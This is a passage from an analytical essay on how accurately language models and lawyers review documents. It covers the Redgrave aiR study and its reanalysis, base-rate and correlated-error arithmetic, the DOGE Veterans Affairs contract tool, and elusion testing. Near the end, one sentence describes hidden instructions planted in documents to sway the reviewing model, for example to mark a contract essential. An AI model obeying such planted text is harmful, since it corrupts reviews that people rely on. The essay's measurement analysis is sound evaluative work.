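Testing the argument properly would require counts of the messages the software read, the messages it flagged, the flags a person opened and the flags that led to action. Suppose an office has time for 200 investigations a year and its model flags 2,500 people. If the office doubles what the model reads, and follow-up is the limit, it will have about 5,000 flags and still 200 investigations. Hiring more investigators would raise the number of investigations. The test would also need to record how each investigation began, because the total could stay at 200 while the people under investigation changed from those a witness had reported to those only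 a model had noticed.

The FBI publishes something close to this for one small category, searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Since 2024 the law has allowed these searches mainly so that prosecutors can meet their duty to disclose evidence in court cases. In the year to November 2024, the bureau recorded 113 such searches for disclosure purposes, and agents opened the results of 114 evidence-of-crime searches, one of which predated the new law. The following year there were 1,081 searches, but agents opened the results of only 245. A limit on follow-up would produce this pattern. ODNI offers another explanation, that many searches return nothing or nothing relevant, but it does not say how many of the other 836 had results that nobody looked at.

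## How accurate machine review is beside human review

The FBI's figures show how many searches agents ran and how many results they opened, but not how often the software found the right messages. Lawyers have studied search accuracy for forty years, because the other side in a lawsuit can complain to a judge if a review misses too much. The first well-known result came in 1985, when Blair and Maron reported that legal staff had found far fewer of the relevant documents than they believed. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported that technology-assisted review could be more effective and more efficient than having people read everything.

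In 2012 Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck cited several such studies in the first federal ruling to approve the method, according to the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) interprets the *Schulte v. LinkedIn* decision as a sign that courts will treat review by language models as a new form of the same method.

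In 2020 the lawyer Robert Keeling and several colleagues argued that human lawyers were still better than machines at reviewing documents. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the supposedly human side of that comparison was software followed by human review, so it could not show that people do better on their own. Keeling told an audience at Vanderbilt Law School that he had at first been "very skeptical" that generative AI could judge relevance. He has since published two studies in its favour, and Cormack and Grossman have again objected that he compared unlike things.

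### The Redgrave study

Keeling's comparison at his law firm, Redgrave, used 45,004 publicly archived documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Redgrave published the results in June 2026. The test was deliberately hard. Keeling explains that a sales email about an opioid counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements.

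One review used Relativity's aiR for Review, which is built on a language model. The other used Relativity's older active-learning software, which updates its ranking of the documents as people label them. Contract lawyers working for Cimplifi, a review company, did the labelling. Cimplifi says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the lawyers did not know they were part of a study.

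An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents, without seeing either result, and judged 73 of them responsive. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which account for sampling error.

| In the expert's sample | aiR | Older workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Irrelevant documents flagged | 160 | 73 |
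| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

The ranges for recall do not overlap, so aiR's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges for precision do overlap, so the older workflow's advantage there is less certain. aiR found 17 more responsive documents and flagged 104 more documents in total, or about six for each additional responsive one. If the sample is typical, aiR flagged about 10,100 documents in the whole collection and the older workflow about 5,400.

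Cameron, a legal technology analyst who read the full working paper, notes that the researchers counted close calls against aiR. He also reports that the older workflow had scored 100 per cent recall on its own quality check. That check missed responsive documents that the lawyers had opened and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives another reason to distrust samples of discarded documents: the people checking them know that someone has already rejected every one.

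Relativity calls the study independent. The company also distributes the study, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes it with the promise of a 98 per cent cut in review hours.

### Comparing like with like

Redgrave gave its data to outside researchers, which few firms do. In October, Cormack and Grossman (2026) used the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* to argue that the two recall figures measure different tasks.

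Their argument depends on whether a lawyer reviews the software's selections. In a filtered review, a document the software selects goes to the other side only if a lawyer agrees. In an unfiltered review, everything the software selects counts as responsive. Redgrave's older workflow was filtered, and aiR's was unfiltered.

The filter made a large difference because the contract lawyers rejected many documents that the expert wanted. The older software showed them about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, and they rejected roughly 24. No software could have exceeded 64 per cent recall if those lawyers had a veto. When Cormack and Grossman gave them a veto over aiR's selections too, aiR's recall fell from 87.7 to 59.5 per cent, slightly below the older workflow's.

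Cormack and Grossman also compared the two reviews without the lawyers. aiR stayed at 88 per cent and the older software reached 97.2 per cent. The older software's lead is less impressive because its figure appears to count all 34,409 documents it had queued for the lawyers. Those made up 76 per cent of the collection, and more than nine in ten would have been irrelevant. aiR flagged only about 22 per cent of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that an unfiltered review with the older software would probably not be worth its cost.

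It is fairer to compare how many responsive documents each tool has found after selecting the same number of documents. Cormack and Grossman plotted this as a curve for the older software and found that aiR did better at some points. But they report that aiR's results were within sampling error of the curve, and that the remaining differences had little practical significance.

Most of the older workflow's misses came from the contract lawyers, and aiR avoided those misses because nobody filtered its results. Its 88 per cent recall and 98 per cent saving in hours both depend on skipping that human check. This is an advantage for a firm willing to hand over whatever the model selects, but a firm that wants people to check the selections first would lose much of it. At 40 documents an hour, reading the 10,100 documents aiR flagged would take about 250 hours on top of the 18 that Redgrave reported.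 The total would still be far below 1,123 hours, but recall would fall to about 60 per cent if the readers made the same decisions as Cimplifi's lawyers.

### An older method and 2,000 judgements

Cormack and Grossman then ran two learning methods they had published in 2014 and 2016. The first, continuous active learning, retrains after each reviewer decision before picking the next document. It outperformed both of Redgrave's reviews throughout the filtered task and matched the older workflow's recall with less reading.

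The second method, S-CAL, needs people to judge only a fixed statistical sample. It learns from those judgements, ranks the entire collection and estimates how many relevant documents lie above any given point in the ranking. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, leaving out the expert's 1,000 documents because those were used to test it. They repeated the process 20 times and averaged the results. S-CAL roughly matched aiR, whether or not aiR's borderline documents were included.

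S-CAL also agreed with the expert slightly more than the lawyers who had trained it did. This is possible because a program that learns from 2,000 decisions can pick up the general pattern and ignore some of the individual mistakes. Cormack and Grossman had seen the same effect in an earlier study. The sample here had only 73 responsive documents, too few to firmly establish such a small difference.

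Contract lawyers reviewing 40 documents an hour would need 50 hours to make 2,000 judgements, compared with 18 hours of lawyers' time for aiR. At the usual hourly rates, those 50 hours would cost $1,250 to $2,000. Converting the documents to numerical form takes less than an hour, and S-CAL then trains and runs in eight seconds on an ordinary computer. Nobody outside Relativity can complete the cost comparison, because the company declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription includes or what it charges for additional use.

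Both methods would scale well to the full Mallinckrodt collection of 1.4 million documents, because neither the 2,000 judgements nor the work of writing aiR's instructions would need to grow with it. If lawyers instead read every document likely to be responsive, their work would grow with the number of responsive documents, perhaps tenfold or more.

Cormack and Grossman list several limits of the evidence. It comes from one case, one team of lawyers and one attempt at writing instructions, and Redgrave has kept those instructions confidential. The 45,004 documents were not a random selection from the full collection. Opioid litigation has also had years of press coverage, so the results may not carry over to a case nobody has written about. A language model may well have learned about Mallinckrodt from that coverage, which would help aiR but not S-CAL. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest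 in the results, since they invented the methods that did so well.

They also dispute Keeling's explanation that aiR's precision was low because only about 7 per cent of the collection was responsive. They reply that the reviews in their 2011 study reached between 67 and 88 per cent precision on topics where no more than 1.5 per cent of the emails were relevant. Keeling is right that rarity lowers precision if a tool's error rates stay the same, but the 2011 results show that rarity doesn't always lead to low precision. Those topics may, however, have been easier to judge than reckless disregard of drug-marketing rules.

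Neither Redgrave nor Relativity appears to have replied to the reanalysis in public.

### Reviewers who disagree

All of these scores treat the expert's judgements as correct. Researchers measure how far two people's judgements agree using overlap, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both people label responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. In Redgrave's sample, the expert and the contract lawyers both labelled 47 documents responsive. The expert alone labelled another 26 responsive, and the lawyers alone another 73, so the overlap is 47 out of 146, or 0.322.

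That is low, but it is ordinary. Cormack and Grossman set it beside results from earlier research.

| Who judged the same documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| One state archivist, on two occasions | 0.602 to 0.806 |
| Redgrave's expert and aiR, without borderline documents | 0.421 |
| Redgrave's expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Redgrave's expert and the contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Retired analysts and the original assessor | 0.295 and 0.350 |
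| Redgrave's expert and aiR, with borderline documents | 0.275 |
| Two later teams and the original review in a US Justice Department inquiry | 0.158 and 0.163 |

The rows come from different collections, so only the four about Redgrave's expert are directly comparable. Among those, aiR's stricter setting agreed most closely with the expert, ahead of S-CAL and the lawyers. This result favours aiR, though the reanalysis does not discuss it at length. It may mean that the model reads documents better, or that whoever wrote its instructions happened to understand the case much as the expert did.

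A reviewer's measured accuracy depends on whose coding is the standard. If the lawyers' decisions were the standard, the expert would have found 47 of 120 responsive documents, or 39 per cent recall, with 64 per cent precision. Most people would trust the expert over the contract lawyers, but they could not justify that choice from these figures. Cormack and Grossman stress that disagreement does not make either review unreasonable.

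The archivist's results suggest an upper limit for any tool. If he marked the same number of documents each time, an overlap of 0.602 would mean that his second attempt had 75 per cent recall and precision against his first, and an overlap of 0.806 would mean about 89 per cent for both. A tool that scores much higher than that against one person's labels has probably learned that person's habits or had an easy set of documents.

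Redgrave's expert was not perfectly consistent either. After his blind review, he re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had flagged, this time with aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed 12 per cent of the responsive documents in his blind review, and aiR's recall would rise to 89 per cent and its precision to 33 per cent. The older workflow's recall would be between 57 and 69 per cent, depending on how many of the ten its lawyers had caught.

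Keeling presents the ten documents on which the expert changed his mind as ones he had overlooked. Cameron points out that the model's fluent reasoning may simply have persuaded the expert, and that there was no second expert to decide which explanation was right. Nobody showed the expert arguments against the 73 documents he had accepted, although some of those arguments might have changed his mind too.

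Research on web search, where judges rate how well a passage answers a query, has produced similar results. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that the most capable models agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another. This comparison is approximate because the human figures came from different test collections. As the title says, models can also be fooled into labelling a document as relevant, in ways that a careful person might not be.

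A tool with 88 per cent recall has therefore found 88 per cent of what one person would have chosen. That is still useful if the person is the lawyer who has to sign off the review. But a lead of a few points over another tool means little unless both did the same task on the same documents, with the same person marking them.

### Borderline documents in the Florida study

Keeling's firm also tested aiR on a real, closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports 83.9 per cent recall and 84.7 per cent precision in its final version, published in the spring 2026 issue of the University of Florida's Journal of Technology Law & Policy. These figures replace the 89 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision in an earlier excerpt, which was marked as subject to revision.

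The published article does not mention the earlier recall figure. It reports that two lawyers reviewed the full sample, and its line for responsive documents "identified in conflict review" now reads "N/A". The draft may have rechecked only the documents on which aiR and the original reviewers disagreed. That would miss any responsive document that both had rejected, making recall look higher.

The sample had 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, and the two lawyers judged 559 of them responsive. aiR flagged 554 and was right about 469. Of the 90 responsive documents it missed, it had graded 69 as borderline, confidently rejected only 10, and either treated the other 11 as junk or failed to process them. A user who also accepted the borderline documents would get 69 more responsive documents and 299 irrelevant ones, a little over four irrelevant documents for each responsive one.

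| Test of aiR | Base rate | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida study, borderline left out | 34.9% | 83.9% | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Florida study, borderline included | 34.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 36.9% |
| Redgrave study, borderline included | 7.3% | 87.7% | 28.6% | 17.3% |

The first two rows show the usual trade-off between recall and precision when only the model's cutoff changes. Omrani and colleagues, who also counted borderline scores as responsive, got almost the same result as the second row in their 2024 test, with 96 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision. A vendor can truthfully advertise either 96 per cent recall or 85 per cent precision from the same test, so a buyer needs both figures at the same cutoff.

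The last two rows show why precision in one case is a poor guide to precision in the next. With borderline documents included, aiR wrongly flagged a much larger share of the irrelevant documents in the Florida study than in Redgrave's. Its precision was still twice as high in Florida, because relevant documents were nearly five times as common there.

The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an ordinary lawsuit, a missed email may hide the best evidence, while an irrelevant one wastes a minute or two of a reader's time. In a search for confidential legal advice, a miss can give the other side a document it should never see, but over-flagging means withholding documents without good reason, and the other side can challenge each one. aiR's grades allow only two workable cutoffs, which Cormack and Grossman consider a weakness. S-CAL ranks every document, so a lawyer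 can stop at any point and see the estimated recall there.

The Florida figures probably overstate aiR's accuracy a little. The two lawyers who marked its results had led the original review, and the article uses much the same terms to describe the people who settled disagreements while the team was refining aiR's instructions. If they were the same people, the team had tuned the tool to the judgement of its markers. The two lawyers also split the 1,600 documents, so nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed with each other. And the team had first removed about 6 per cent of the documents because they contained no text, or too little or too much for the tool.

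Keeling and colleagues conclude that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the original lawyers and raised fewer false alarms. They do not publish the lawyers' own recall or precision, so readers cannot check this conclusion. There is limited evidence from the early rounds, where aiR and the original lawyers disagreed 16 times across two sets of 50 documents, and the people who settled the disagreements sided with aiR nine times.

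### Model price and accuracy

Keeling and colleagues understood aiR to be running a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which is old by the standards of late 2026. One might expect a newer or more expensive model to do better. The main evidence on price is DecoverAI's test of nine models on 100 documents, 27 of which were responsive.

ComplexDiscovery reports the scores as F1, which combines recall and precision. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.868 at about two cents a document. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-8 came second to last, scoring 0.760 at four times that price. The cheapest model, at about an eighth of a cent a document, scored within 0.075 of Qwen.

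DecoverAI's test is much too small to rank nine models. Qwen's scores correspond to finding 23 of the 27 responsive documents while flagging 26 in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.815 for about an eighth of the price, found 22 while flagging 27. The difference is one miss and two false alarms in 100 documents, and a second run or a second person's labels could easily reverse the order. DecoverAI ran the test once and calls it "indicative, not audited". The test does show that a high price does not guarantee a better result.

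It is also the clearest example of how recall alone can mislead. The model with the highest recall, claude-sonnet-4-6, found 26 of the 27 responsive documents but flagged 58 in total, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

DecoverAI concludes that the system around the model, including how it splits the task into steps, sets the limit on accuracy. The company sells such a system and tested only its own, so it cannot know whether a different one would have separated the models more. LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, compared 11 models on contracts and ranked its own system first. Percipient, which sells legal services, had experienced lawyers grade ten model variants on a task with 78 documents, and nine finished within eight points of one another. On a question about insurance coverage that required more reasoning, the gaps reached 37 points. This suggests that model choice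 matters less for sorting documents than for analysing them, though Redgrave's definition of a responsive document shows that sorting can also require a lot of analysis.

### Dates, tick boxes and summaries

aiR's good score for responsiveness in the Florida study did not extend to other tasks in the same case. aiR also assigned documents to ten legal issues. For an issue limited to 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but also tagged 76 that did not belong, because it did not have access to the dates in the documents' metadata. For another issue, where the evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts, aiR tagged 23 documents and the original reviewers tagged 57, with only 13 in common.

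The original reviewers were sometimes wrong about the issues too. Two of the case's review managers looked at the 380 documents on which aiR and the reviewers had disagreed. They sided entirely with aiR on 167 and entirely with the reviewers on 126, and their verdicts on the other 87 were mixed.

aiR did worst on the company's workpapers, and the researchers gave up on them after trying a small sample. The export software had separated each workpaper from the cover page that explained it. Many were templates, and aiR had trouble telling the standard wording from what someone had filled in. It also could not tell whether a box was ticked, because the tick did not survive the conversion to text. Better preparation could solve some of these problems, for instance by filtering for the right year first or joining each cover page to its document. A model that reads images of pages might also see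 the ticks.

Summaries are harder to score than labels. Cameron observes that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels, although the same software licence also lets lawyers produce chronologies and accounts of a case. An expert can label 1,000 documents and count how many of the model's labels match, but there is no similar set of correct answers for a chronology. Citations help a reader find the source, but as Grossman points out, they do not prove that the model interpreted it correctly.

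## What small error rates do across millions of documents

In Keeling's two tests of aiR, about 7 per cent of the documents were responsive in one and about 35 per cent in the other. In many searches, the share is much smaller. An agency looking for people who plan violence, or a company looking for a leaked secret, may need to find a few dozen messages among millions. Even a very low false-alarm rate then produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

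### A hundred targets in ten million messages

Suppose ten million messages include 100 that an investigator needs. A model finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That would be an excellent false positive rate, since aiR's lowest in Keeling's studies was 8.2 per cent. But 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 irrelevant messages is about 10,000, so only 95 of roughly 10,095 flags are right, a precision of 0.9 per cent.

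*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table applies it to the same model as targets become rarer.

| Targets in ten million messages | Targets flagged | Irrelevant messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 9,000 | 99.1% |
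| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 90.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The image-sharing site Pinterest faces odds like those in the middle row. Every day it has a model label a sample of what users saw, to estimate how much of it broke the site's rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of views go to such content, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the model's detections wrong. Pinterest's engineers therefore word the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

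A flag is still informative when precision is 0.9 per cent, because it raises the chance that a message is a target from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) expresses this in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 950 here. It is a mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, to conclude that a flagged message is almost certainly a target because the model flags only one innocent message in 1,000. The same reasoning can be nearly right for DNA, where a search of a million profiles should produce almost no coincidental matches, but surveillance that combines several ordinary traits might produce 100 in a population of that size.

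Whether 0.9 per cent is good enough depends on what people do with the flagged messages. At 40 an hour, they could read them all in about 250 hours, compared with 250,000 for the whole collection, which would be a great help to a lawyer looking for evidence. But if an agency opens a file on everyone the model flags, it opens about 10,000 files on the wrong people.

Overall accuracy hides all of this, as it may have done with the State Department's cables. A program that flagged none of the ten million messages would score higher than the model in the example. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, found real cases of this when they re-examined tests of models that screen scientific papers for literature reviews. One small model was 96 per cent accurate on 4,496 papers but found none of the 172 relevant ones. In a set of 9,695 papers, the most accurate model missed 63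 per cent of the relevant ones. Another model missed only 6 per cent, and it ranked first when the researchers counted a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm.

### Adding a second pass

An operator can run the flagged messages through a model again. If this second pass also has 95 per cent recall, makes its mistakes independently of the first, and clears 99 per cent of the false flags, precision rises to 47 per cent. If it instead repeats half of the first pass's 10,000 false flags, those 5,000 remain, along with 1 per cent of the other 5,000, and precision stays below 2 per cent.

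| | Targets kept | False flags left | Precision | Hours to read the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 252 |
| With an independent second pass | 90 | 100 | 47% | 5 |
| With a second pass that repeats half the mistakes | 90 | 5,050 | 1.8% | 129 |

The formula behind this difference appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

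p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The part before the plus sign is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the overlap is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent, but it can be as high as 5 per cent if they are correlated. In the ten-million example, the rates are 0.1 and 1 per cent, and with a correlation of only 0.16, half of the false flags get through. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of pairs of open models. Those models made far more errors than those in the example, so the two correlations are only roughly comparable.

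Each extra pass can also lose targets. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that recall multiplies across stages. If a keyword search, a software ranking and a human review each find 70 per cent of the relevant documents that reach them, together they find 34 per cent. A second pass that makes much the same judgements as the first will lose fewer targets than this calculation suggests, but it will also clear fewer false flags, because it tends to accept whatever the first accepted.

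### Why a model repeats its mistakes

Suppose the investigator is looking for threats, and the model takes a football fan's "we'll murder them on Saturday" literally. It will probably flag similar remarks in every inbox, because the same model reads every message with the same instruction. A second pass with that model is likely to misread them again. Fifty human readers would make more varied mistakes. One might know nothing about football and another might be tired, but a colleague checking their flags would catch many of the errors. But people working from the same written guidance can share a misunderstanding, as the contract lawyers in the Redgrave study may have done.

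Repeated errors are easier to fix, though, once somebody notices the pattern. The researchers in Santa Clara could remove their model's fair-housing mistakes with one filter, which would not have worked on the scattered mistakes of 50 readers.

Using another company's model for the second pass sounds like a way round the problem, but it helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

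independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models this comes to 2.2, and at that correlation adding more models could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instruction made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

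Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people provides 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. The comparison is biased in people's favour. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human labellers as correct and drew the panels from the same labels, so a mistake that most labellers made would not count as an error.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong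 answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

Voting among models doesn't help with questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems. That is more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so testing models two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is.

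Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but if one model wrongly ranks a suitable applicant low, others are likely to do so too.

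None of these experiments ran a second pass over real private messages. Pinterest's tests are closer to practice and give voting some support. In one of two policy areas, a majority vote of three models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer. But its F1 score was 1.8 points below the reviewer's in that area and 0.6 points below in the other. A majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than the single reviewer, which fits the idea that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do.

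When an operator chooses a second model, its accuracy seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family. In one of Gorbett's tests, which used each model's internal activity to estimate its judgement, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and in another version of the test that share rose slightly.

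Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no hand labelling. The operator puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This caught 30 to 78 per cent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that takes the football fan for a killer both times.

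### When the choice of model decides the result

Models that share many errors can still disagree often. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that leading models with similar scores gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the questions on two standard tests. They then had eight models re-mark children's essays from a trial of reading lessons. Every model's marks showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 when people marked the essays. In a study of Russian state television, changing the model reversed the finding. Some models' labels suggested that broadcasts credited officials with good economic news, while others suggested that broadcasts blamed them for bad news.

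In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. A dishonest researcher could have found a false effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed by picking from these models and a few rewordings of the instruction.

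Wording the instructions carefully did little to prevent honest mistakes. The choice of instruction explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for, while the type of task explained 21 per cent. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most fragile. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions.

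### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The tool that DOGE used to review Veterans Affairs contracts made many mistakes. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the first version on his second day on the job. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia said the department had 90,000 contracts, while the department says it has 76,000.

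The program used a model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one to cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, about 2,500 words, so the second pass could not correct mistakes caused by missing the rest.

The instructions, which ProPublica published with comments from experts, did not define "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant". They also left much of "direct patient care" open to interpretation, although the model cited that phrase in nearly every justification. The model marked internet service for the department's offices as munchable because it was "multiple layers removed" from patients. It also marked for cancellation a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had recorded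 every detail of the contract as "not found".

The short extracts probably also caused the model to miss contracts. It had instructions to cancel diversity programmes but flagged very few contracts for that reason, and procurement experts said such programmes would rarely be mentioned in the first few pages.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, and counting how often each value occurred would have exposed the problem. ProPublica's reporters found that the instructions had been corrected only for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Such corrections could be expected to lengthen the list of flagged contracts, whether or not they made it more accurate.

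Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes are always made" and that he would never recommend following the code's output blindly. He blamed a lack of time and the older models the department had under contract. He said staff later corrected the contract values and nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and the department would not end a service to veterans without a contingency plan.

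ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That does not prove the model's flags caused the cancellations. Nobody has published how many flags were right, so the tool's precision is unknown. GIJN reports that Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation after the story appeared.

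Lavingia put a version of the code online in late March, and contractors then wrote to ask him how to avoid losing their contracts. Documents can also contain text aimed at the model reading them, such as a hidden instruction to mark a contract as essential. Error rates measured on ordinary documents don't include errors caused by such text.

### What a clean elusion test leaves open

e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes a strict elusion test, which a review passes only if a random sample of its discards contains no relevant document. If a share e of the discards is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit for e of about 3 ÷ n. Finding no misses in 1,500 discards therefore still allows a miss rate of 0.2 per cent, or about 2,000 misses per million. That sample is typical of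 American litigation, where Sidley, a law firm, reports a usual range of 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

Two thousand misses may be tolerable in a lawsuit if the review found 50,000 relevant documents, because recall would still be at least 96 per cent. The test is almost useless in the search for 100 messages among ten million. Even if the model had missed all 100, a sample of 1,500 discards would contain none of them more than 98 per cent of the time. To show that the model had missed no more than 20, people would have to read about 1.5 million discards without finding a target, which would take 37,500 hours.

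If the sample does contain misses, the estimate has a wide range. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, reviewers find three relevant documents among 1,078 discards. That implies between 60 and 810 misses in the whole discard pile, and recall between 83 and 99 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to false flags. The Santa Clara model made none on its test pages, but only about 220 of those pages had no covenant, so its actual false positive rate could have been as high as 1.4 per cent. At that rate, it would produce more than 70,000 false flags over 5.2 million pages. The team's later check of 200 flagged pages was therefore much better evidence of precision.

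An elusion test samples only discarded documents, so it cannot detect documents that were wrongly flagged. It also misses relevant documents that a person opened and wrongly rejected, as in the Redgrave study. ACEDS illustrates this with a review of five million documents, in which people accept 250,000, reject 750,000 and never open the rest. Sampling only the unopened documents gives an estimated recall of 76 per cent. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37 per cent, because 40 per cent of the rejected documents are relevant. Judges in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all three groups.

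### Audits by subgroup

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose 5 per cent of the ten million messages are in a minority language, and the model wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of those but only 0.026 per cent of the others. The overall false positive rate would be 0.1 per cent, but about 7,500 of the 10,000 false flags would be on messages from people who write in that language. A random sample of 1,500 messages would include about 75 in that language and perhaps one false flag, too few to reveal the difference. Auditors who drew all 1,500 messages from that language would expect to find about 22 false flags.

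Errors concentrated in one group can do more harm than a larger number of random errors. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 85 per cent accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6 per cent accurate but mostly overlooked side effects in patients who had taken the new drug, and its labels gave an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was.

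Auditors therefore need a separate random sample for each group that matters, such as each language, type of document or office. Checking 1,500 documents in each of 20 groups would take 750 hours at 40 documents an hour. Auditors also have to repeat the audit when the model changes, since Pinterest found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between leading models.

Auditors cannot find a problem in a group that nobody thought to define. For example, an auditor who compares error rates across languages will not discover that the model misreads nurses' jokes. If auditors misread documents in the same way as the model, they will mark its errors as correct.

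### Correcting the total

Some users need only a total, such as the share of complaints about a fault. They can correct the model's count without finding each error, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true share of targets, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share that the model flags, p, combines correct and false flags:

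p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

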